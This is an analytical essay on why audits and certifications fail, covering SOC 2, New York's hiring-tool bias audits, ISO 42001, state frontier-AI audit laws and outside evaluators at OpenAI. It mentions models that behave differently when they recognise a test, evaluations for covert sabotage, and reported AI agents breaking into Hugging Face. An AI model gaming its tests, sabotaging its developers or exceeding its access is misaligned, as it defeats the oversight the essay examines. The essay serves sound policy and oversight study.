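American accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, usually every three years, in which accountants from another firm examine a sample of their work. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers how to deal with SOC 2 reports produced in bulk. The AICPA's concern predated the Delve allegations. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the Journal of Accountancy article on the guidance, does not mention Delve but refers to a February article on "fast and easy" audits.

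The guidance warns that reading the file of a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. Reviewers should ask what software the firm uses, whether its audits take a plausible amount of time, and whether it adapts them to each client. If the answers are worrying, they should pull several reports, often about five, signed by different partners. They should then compare these with one another and with the previous year's reports, looking for identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes and tests.

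An audit counts as "nonconforming" if the firm did not design it around the client's own risks. A firm with such audits is more likely to receive a poor review and to have to change its quality controls or let an outsider check its finished work. The AICPA has experts re-examine some reviewers' conclusions, and it also planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews in June 2026.

If the allegations are accurate, this method would have exposed the pattern immediately, since almost any two of the drafts would have matched. It works less well when a firm uses a template for only some clients. If half of a firm's reports came from one template, a random sample of five would have an 81% chance of including at least two of them. If a tenth did, the chance would be 8%. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing the fastest audits, which is presumably why the guidance includes questions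 about timing.

Reviewers would miss a template shared among several audit firms, because each review covers only one firm. A firm could also avoid detection by rewording each report, which AI now makes easy. And because the comparison only tests reports against each other, it would miss false reports that differed from one another. The reviewer could find those only by checking the clients' systems. In a back-check like those in Gujarat, someone independent would log in to a client's cloud account soon after the audit and see whether the backups exist.

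An audit firm chooses and pays its peer reviewer, so the client-pays model applies to peer review too. A fast-growing firm can also sign hundreds of reports between reviews. The peer review scheme doesn't cover ISO 27001 certificates, because accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers that issue them.

### Cheap paperwork and unread reports

Producing misleading evidence used to take work. Whoever deceived Wirecard's auditor needed forged bank documents and cooperative business partners, and even a symbolic ISO certificate required someone to write the manuals. By DeepDelver's account, becoming "compliant" through Delve took about four hours plus two for each employee, or 44 hours for a company of twenty, while doing the work properly afterwards took DeepDelver's company more than 200. A complete file therefore no longer shows that a company made much effort. The article describes Delve's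 product as mostly forms with the answers already filled in, so the supposed shortcut did not need advanced AI.

Mass production makes fraud easier to detect in one respect, because 259 identical results look wrong to anyone who sees them together, while a single forged letter looks like any other. Before the leak, hardly anyone outside Delve and the audit firms could compare the results, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and each buyer normally sees only those of its own suppliers. A large bank with several suppliers that used Delve could have compared their reports.

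Buyers seldom look that closely. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers never opened the company's report and just ticked a box. This is one company's experience, but others in the field describe the same habit. *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, argues that buyers often accept reports without checking what they cover. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, by the accounting commentator Oliver, calls SOC 2 a "checkbox exercise". An auditor whose reports nobody reads has little to lose by writing them badly, so concern for its reputation gives it almost no reason to be careful.

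Some buyers did ask for more evidence, namely the penetration test that DeepDelver's company claimed to have had and its latest risk assessment. The company could not answer honestly without endangering the sales, and it lost several while it tried to do the missing work. A forged test report might have satisfied those buyers, unless one had called the testing firm.

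## Audits of AI systems and their developers

An audit of an AI system is supposed to establish how the system treats people or how well its developer controls it. Auditors have much less practice at either than at checking data security. New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial software, for tools that screen job applicants. Its Local Law 144 passed in 2021 and has been enforced since July 2023, so there is evidence on how it has worked. Most of the newer rules for developers of powerful models have barely started.

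### What a New York bias audit measures

An employer that uses a hiring tool covered by the law must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

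American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains.

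The required calculation leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so a program that picked at random from thousands of applicants would score close to 1 for every large group. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice has mostly meant indigenous applicants.

Auditors normally use records of past applications, which they may pool from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains very little data about its own hiring. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city set no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 audit reports, covering 116 audits, and found that 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the results did not measure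 the hiring tool.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and the law forbids auditors to guess. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not given their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is the worst case, since the missing applicants would not all belong to one group. If they had the same mix as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

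### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40% needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool with the weights reversed does not, provided the score never overrules other conclusions.

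Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since they might use no such tool, have decided that the law did not cover theirs, or have posted the report where the students could not find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that appears to have posted nothing is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

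The published results are probably better than the unpublished ones. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in these reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, without explaining why. Companies have a motive to withhold reports, because a published ratio could help an applicant sue, and the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day may look like the smaller risk. Credit-rating shopping also hid bad ratings, though issuers who dropped an agency broke no rule.

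The results are less favorable in Gerchick and colleagues' larger, later collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from how the audits were counted, since an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

The city has no list of approved auditors. An auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool, but the employer or vendor still hires the auditor. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most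 employers rent their tools, and according to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors usually cannot inspect the vendor's software or training data.

### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined two years of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city mostly waits for complaints, so the comptroller's staff phoned its hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

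The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it declined to look for violations unless it received a complaint, or to fully investigate those the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

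### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the format of the ISO management standards to organisations that develop or use AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and monitor them in use. The standard also lists controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation must explain which it applies and which it leaves out. Certification works much as it does for ISO 9001.

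Like ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of performance, and the certifier does not have to test the model. A company whose software gives patients dangerous advice in 1 answer out of 50 can be certified if it has assessed the risk, judged it acceptable by its own criteria and followed its own plan for managing it. The company can also replace the model without a new certificate if it follows its procedure for making changes. The certificate is some evidence that a named person is responsible for the software and that there is a process for receiving complaints, but a hospital needs test results to know how often the answers are wrong.

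Some newer products include testing. The AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 rules, and a company called AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certificate that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### The Illinois and California laws

In 2026, Illinois went further than New York City with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which covers large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. From 2028, these developers must have an independent auditor check every year whether they comply with the act and assess their internal controls for ensuring compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

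The act requires each developer to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Much of the audit will therefore check whether a developer followed its own framework. A vague framework would be easier to satisfy than one with precise limits. ISO 14001 similarly lets a factory choose its own targets.

The auditor gets much better access than in New York. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body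 has an explicit right to read the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court or a later law might still require its disclosure.

California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme, starting on 1 January 2027, in which a state agency oversees "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. These organizations will have to show suitable expertise, according to the California State Senate press release. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. New York City has neither a registry of auditors nor a test of their competence, so these laws fill a gap, but they do not require any developer to give auditors access.

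### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

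The signatories met government officials again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against.

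Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced with four organisations in November. California had just sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents of "loss of control", including one in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

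| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

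Depending on the task, the evaluators may see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers. No earlier arrangement in this field seems to have promised as much access. But in Apollo's project, in which six people will work for four months and publish two reports, OpenAI may withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek. OpenAI may also have confidential data and some evidence removed from the reports, but it may not remove a conclusion because it is unfavourable.

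### Products that recognise their test

Some AI models act differently when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to do this, but a model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from the steering, speed, air pressure and engine running time, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University came across it by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on the road, and the company admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015.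 About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Someone who could read the software and knew what to look for might also have found it. Evaluators of AI models have the same two options: to examine records of ordinary use or to look inside the system and its training. An evaluator who can only send test questions can do neither, which is a strong argument for the access that OpenAI has promised. New York's bias audits have an advantage when they use records of real applications, because the tool was not being tested when it processed them.

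### Independence, access and payment

Supporters of AI auditing often compare it to financial auditing. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, AI auditors will act like accounting firms that investigate and verify. But financial audits failed at Wirecard even though accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, and there is no comparable agreement on what makes an AI model safe enough. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but these have yet to be worked out for frontier models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

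Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, doubts that testing is enough. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she told an interviewer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote warns that companies could capture their auditors and that audit rules could shield large firms from smaller rivals. It also notes that most industry proposals concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights, which the New York law addresses. Under the accord, the developer's staff respond to what the auditor finds, and a committee of its board oversees them. In Gujarat, by contrast, factories reduced their pollution because a regulator could cut off their electricity.

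Critics also worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit as proof of good conduct. In one example from New York, a vendor claimed that its bias audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

Supporters of audit laws can argue that New York's law failed for reasons legislators can fix. Gerchick and colleagues, whose findings are among the most damaging, recommend better audit laws that would create a central public archive, keep old reports online and set a standard format. Illinois has already removed the largest loophole by covering a defined class of developers instead of letting each employer decide whether it is covered, but it has not solved the problem of who reads the results.

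How much to publish is the hardest question, because there are good reasons for secrecy. Publishing full instructions for making a model help with a cyberattack would be dangerous, and developers may be more candid with an auditor whose report will not be used in a lawsuit. Amodei has argued that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has also endorsed editorial independence, according to Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*. The column proposes that an independent security expert, not the developer, should decide what to leave out, and that the published report should record the reasons and any serious disagreement. Apollo's terms protect its conclusions but let OpenAI remove some of the evidence, so readers will sometimes have to take Apollo's word. The report should at least tell them what Apollo was not allowed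 to see, since a finding of no sabotage means little if the relevant records were off limits.

How AI auditors are paid deserves more attention than it has had. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have a reason to please clients who might hire them again next year, even if the contract doesn't mention future work. Only six companies signed the accord, so an evaluator that specialises in frontier models could lose a sixth of its potential clients by offending one. Research groups such as METR may be less vulnerable, because their standing depends on findings that other researchers respect. A regulator could also assign the auditors, as Gujarat did, but few people are qualified to examine these models, and many of them have probably worked for the companies that build them.

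## What the cases share and how often gatekeepers fail

In all eight cases below, people took an approval to mean more than the gatekeeper had established.

| Approval | What people took it to mean | What the gatekeeper examined | Who chose and paid the gatekeeper | Who or what exposed the failure | Cost to the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA ratings of CDOs | Default is almost impossible | A model of the pool, then adjustments outside it | The underwriter or issuer | Downgrades, then researchers and a Senate inquiry | Settlements of about $1.4 billion (S&P) and $864 million (Moody's) |
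| EY's opinions on Wirecard | The profits and the cash exist | Letters and managers' statements | Wirecard | Journalists, short sellers and KPMG's special audit | A €500,000 fine and a two-year ban on new audits of listed companies; lawsuits continue |
| ISO 9001 and 14001 certificates | Good products, low pollution | A sample of the management system | The certified firm | Researchers | None on record |
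| SA8000 certificate for Ali Enterprises | The workers are safe | The factory, on a visit by two inspectors | Probably the factory | The fire | None so far; RINA refused to sign a compensation agreement |
| Stability declaration for dam B1 | The dam will hold | Strength calculations | Vale | The collapse | Lawsuits for more than €600 million and a criminal trial, both undecided |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The plant keeps within the limits | Often nothing | The plant | Researchers' back-checks | None on record |
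| SOC 2 reports through Delve | Customers' data is safe | Disputed; allegedly almost nothing | The client, usually from Delve's network | An anonymous customer, after a leak | No confirmed penalty |
| New York bias audits | The hiring tool is fair | Selection rates, often with data missing | The employer or the software vendor | Researchers and the state comptroller | None on record |

None of these gatekeepers came forward on its own. Outsiders exposed most of the failures, and those in Karachi and Brumadinho came to light only after disasters. KPMG is a partial exception because Wirecard was paying it, but it was answering one narrow question and the financial press was waiting for the result.

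The penalties came late. S&P settled about seven years after the financial crisis, and the German regulator fined EY almost three years after Wirecard collapsed. An audit partner deciding whether to sign this year's accounts may have retired by the time any penalty arrives.

### Four kinds of failure

A remedy that works for one of these cases may do nothing for another, because the gatekeepers failed in different ways.

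| Kind of failure | Clearest cases | Cases that fit in part |
|---|---|---|
| The standard did not cover the fact | ISO certificates; New York bias audits | Dam B1, because the declaration did not show the margin of safety |
| The check stopped at documents | Wirecard's trustee accounts | SOC 2 reports through Delve, if the allegations are true |
| The gatekeeper saw the problem and approved | Dam B1; many CDO ratings | Wirecard's 2016 accounts; Gujarat |
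| The client deceived the gatekeeper | Ali Enterprises, if managers prepared the factory for the visit | Wirecard's forged bank documents |

Wirecard fits three of the four descriptions. Forged documents deceived EY, but EY also relied on letters without hearing from the bank and approved the 2016 accounts despite its own written doubts. The distinction matters in the German lawsuits because they depend largely on whether EY acted with intent.

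The declaration for dam B1 failed in two ways. TÜV SÜD's engineers approved the dam despite unfavourable results, and the declaration would have hidden the thin safety margin even if they had had no doubts.

CDO ratings are harder to classify under the four headings. Analysts often overrode their own model's results, which counts as approval despite a known problem. But some of the error came from the model itself, and an honest mistake about the future fits none of the headings. An auditor asked whether money is in an account cannot use that excuse, because the answer does not depend on a forecast.

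The auditors in Gujarat who invented readings did not know how much a plant was polluting, but they knew their reports were false. That is closer to knowing approval than to checking only the documents. If the allegations about Delve are true, the audit firms that signed its reports were careless if they never opened the evidence, and lied if they knew the test results came from a template.

The entry for Ali Enterprises is conditional because nobody has established whether the exits were open during the audit. If they were locked, the audit failed because the inspectors missed or ignored the locked exits, not because the client deceived them.

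### Who finds fraud

Notorious cases cannot show how often gatekeepers fail, but surveys of detected fraud give a wider view. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases in which someone defrauded the organisation they worked for. ACFE members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation, found 15%, and managers' reviews found 13%. External auditors found no more than 3%, although they audited the accounts of 83% of the organisations.

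That figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. A loss of that size is too small to matter in a large company's accounts, and auditors promise only to look for errors large enough to affect readers' decisions. The frauds that external auditors did find were larger, with a median loss more than twice that of frauds exposed by tips.

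Fraud in the accounts themselves is a fairer test of auditors, and they do poorly on it. It made up only 6% of the cases, but the median loss was $1 million and the fraud typically went on for 24 months before anyone noticed. That is long enough for about two annual audits, if the organisation has them.

The survey also shows why checking documents is a weak defence. Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%. Only 11% did not try to conceal the fraud.

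Organisations that used surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and caught the fraud after eight months, while the others lost $149,000 and took sixteen. The difference was smaller for external audits, with losses of $100,000 against $150,000 and detection after twelve months against fifteen. These comparisons are not adjusted for other factors, and well-run organisations probably have several controls at once, so surprise audits may not have caused the whole difference. The pattern agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which is much stronger evidence because it used random assignment.

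External auditors may also have few chances to learn from what they miss. Only 9% of respondents said that anyone had alerted the external auditor once a fraud had come to light.

### How much fraud stays hidden

A survey of detected frauds leaves out the ones that nobody caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the number of uncaught frauds by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search their books. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for another fraud like Enron's.

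The method assumes that fraud had been as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If so, dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients gives the share of fraud that people normally catch. For example, if fraud came to light at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients and 1 in 100 other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third.

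The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

| Type of misconduct | Cases exposed | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, apart from clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
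| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder suits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 59 | 52% |

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" gives a best estimate that people catch one fraud in three, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. The estimate combines frauds that auditors exposed with cases where companies corrected their accounts, because new auditors were best placed to find these. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were allegedly committing securities fraud that shareholder suits later exposed. Dividing by one third suggests that about 10% were committing fraud, caught or not, with a range of 7% to 14%.

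The researchers tested whether Andersen was a bad auditor with bad clients by comparing its clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud, or of the risk of fraud, for 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients did no worse on any of them. When the researchers compared misconduct exposed between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

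As the researchers say, some fraud at Andersen's former clients almost certainly stayed hidden, which would put the true detection rate below a third and make hidden fraud more common than estimated. Enron also made people look harder at every company, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes the estimated detection rate too high.

Other features of the study could make hidden fraud look too common. Corrected accounts are not necessarily fraudulent, and an auditor taking over from a disgraced firm had good reason to be strict about debatable figures. The published figures imply that the alternative measure, fraud that auditors helped to expose, rests on only 7 cases among Andersen's former clients and 14 among the rest. Using the 47% detection rate for shareholder suits would lower the estimated share of companies committing fraud from 10% to about 7%. Because companies settle these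 suits, nobody has proved intent in any of them.

Other studies report similar figures. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates that 10% to 22% of firms misreport their results each year. It also finds that the largest 20% of misstatements make up 92% of the total amount, so a gatekeeper could catch most misstatements and still miss most of the amount misstated.

Auditors helped expose a minority of the frauds that came to light. The frauds they helped expose affected about 1% of large companies a year on average, compared with 3.4% for shareholder suits in general. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different datasets. Also, about a third of the suits in the researchers' earlier data concerned something that an audit of accounts is not meant to catch. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not telling them that its revenue depended on fixing prices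 with Christie's.

The Andersen episode is more encouraging, because it suggests that auditors could find much of what they miss. When new auditors and other outsiders had a strong reason to search, they found about three times as much as usual.

### What audit inspectors find

Public inspections of listed companies' auditors come closer than anything else to providing a regular failure rate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) carries them out in the United States, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in Britain. The American figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) and, for the auditors of brokerage firms, from *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). The British figures come from the *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (FRC, 2026).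 The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Audits inspected | Fell short, latest year | Fell short, year before |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Big Four | 8% | 20% |
| United States, Grant Thornton | 33% | 48% |
| United States, BDO | 34% | 60% |
| United States, auditors of brokerage firms | 66% | More than 75% |
| Britain, six largest firms | 17% | 14% |
| Britain, other firms | 54% | 62% |

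The two countries use different tests, so the rows are not directly comparable. For listed companies, the American figure counts audits with what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency, meaning that its inspectors thought the auditor signed when it "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". The British figure counts audits that needed more than limited improvements. Only three of the 116 British audits needed significant improvements, down from ten the year before. The last row covers 13 audits, so a different result in one of them would change its figure by about 8 percentage points.

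An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct, so a deficient audit is not necessarily a false pass. Suppose a company values a subsidiary at $200 million on the assumption that its sales will grow by 10% a year, and the auditor accepts the assumption without testing it. The inspectors would record a deficiency even if sales later grew by exactly 10%. An 8% deficiency rate therefore does not mean that 8% of companies published false accounts.

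A clean inspection does not mean that the accounts were right. Inspectors examine selected parts of an audit, usually the riskiest, and judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. They do not normally recount the client's stock or call its bank, as a back-check would, so an audit file full of convincing forgeries could pass.

Both regulators mostly pick audits they consider risky or important, which should make the rates look worse than they would across all audits. The effect may be small, though. This year the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality.

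George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, questions the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8% in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the rate had kept falling at its earlier pace, it would have reached between 14% and 17%. He puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four firms' reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks firms may have persuaded the new board to delete findings from the draft reports.

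He admits that this is speculation, and his odds rule out luck but don't favour either explanation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's acting chair described improving preliminary results in 2025, before the new board members arrived in February 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The British results also make low rates at the Big Four easier to believe. A different regulator inspects their British firms, and for the second year running at least 89% of the audits it examined at each of the four needed no more than limited improvements.

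The Big Four's audits have probably improved, but the 8% figure deserves less trust than earlier ones until someone explains it. An audited company can learn more than the public, because the law lets its auditor tell the audit committee which findings the PCAOB dropped. The threat of penalties behind the inspections has also weakened. The PCAOB's financial penalties halved in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

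The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, correctly stresses in its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the reports are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, though the profession has an interest in saying so. But the reports do give investors a way to tell large auditors apart, which Coffee thought they lacked. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap between Deloitte's rate of 5% and BDO's of 34%, although the two firms audit different kinds of company.

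### Evidence that audits help

Failure rates leave out frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an auditor to notice, and errors that auditors found in draft accounts and had corrected before publication. Neither produces a scandal, so a list of cases like the one above makes gatekeepers look less useful than they are.

In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), Lennox and Pittman studied a change in British law that let some private companies stop having audits. They found that companies that kept their audits received better credit ratings, while those that dropped them received worse ones.

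Companies that kept their audits once audits became voluntary got better ratings, apparently because rating agencies took the choice as a sign of an honest or well-run business. An employer might likewise think better of someone who volunteers for a drug test. The better ratings don't prove that audits work, because these companies were audited both before and after the change, so the amount of checking stayed the same.

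Companies that dropped their audits got worse ratings, which is partly evidence that audits are valuable, since lenders lost a check on the accounts. But these companies also revealed that they preferred not to be audited, and the two effects are hard to separate. The study shows only what rating agencies believed about the companies. Better evidence would be whether companies that kept their audits defaulted less often.

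The result implies that when every company must be audited, an honest company cannot set itself apart by choosing an audit. A compulsory audit checks firms with something to hide, but it also removes the information that a free choice would have given.

Swedish evidence suggests that auditors do notice trouble. *Does an audit mandate reduce fraud* examines small private companies before and after a 2011 reform that exempted the smallest from compulsory audits. It finds that auditors' resignations were more strongly linked to accounting fraud when the audit was voluntary. There was no consistent link with tax fraud. An auditor that resigns keeps its name off the accounts, but the company can look for another or, if the law allows, go without one.

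Deterrence is harder to measure, but even a small effect could cover the cost of stricter rules. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of American listed companies each year, or $254 billion in 2004. They compare this with a cost of $19.9 billion a year for complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on audits and internal controls after Enron. The act would break even if it reduced the share of companies starting a fraud by 1 percentage point. The calculation does not show whether it did.

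The strongest evidence that audits can change behaviour still comes from the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat and Italy, where the gains resulted from changing the terms of existing audits.

### Which claims gatekeepers check reliably

Gatekeepers are most reliable when someone outside the client's control can check the claim. A bank can confirm a balance, for example, and a second team of engineers can measure a chimney. Gatekeepers are less reliable when the claim is a judgement. British inspectors found faults in 49% of the audits in which they looked at impairment (whether an asset is still worth what the accounts state). Usually the auditor had not challenged management's assumptions enough. The fault rate was 30% for provisions (estimates of future losses), 26% for inventory and 24% for revenue.

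Inventory doesn't fit the ranking neatly, because auditors can count it, yet it did slightly worse than revenue. Deficiency rates also differed between audit firms. By Ho and Flook's figures, where inspectors examined revenue, they found a deficiency in 8 of 185 Big Four audits (4%) and in 8 of 42 audits by BDO and Grant Thornton (19%).

Claims about the future are weaker still, because nobody can confirm them on the day of signing. Examples are claims about how closely mortgage defaults would correlate and whether a dam will withstand the next disturbance. Inspectors cannot verify conditions that a client can change in minutes, such as whether a door is locked, if the client knows about the visit. Descriptions of how an organisation normally works are similarly weak, because most of the supporting records come from the organisation itself.

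Even easily checked facts can go unchecked. Wirecard's cash and Gujarat's soot were among the easiest things to verify in these cases, yet gatekeepers wrongly passed both for years. An outside source mainly gives a third person an easy way to catch the gatekeeper's failure. The Philippine banks needed only to say that Wirecard was not a customer, whereas years of research have not settled how much ISO 14001 improves a factory.

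This ordering is more certain than any of the rates because several kinds of evidence support it. Only the Gujarat experiment measured false passes directly. It found that about 34% of passes were false under the old system and about 8% under the new one, but it covered one kind of audit in one Indian state. For listed companies, there are inspection results, which measure the quality of audit evidence, and an estimate of hidden fraud based on data two decades old. No comparable rate exists for ISO certificates, factory audits, SOC 2 reports or audits of AI systems, because nobody has published repeat checks of a random sample.

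## How firms run by AI could exploit these checks

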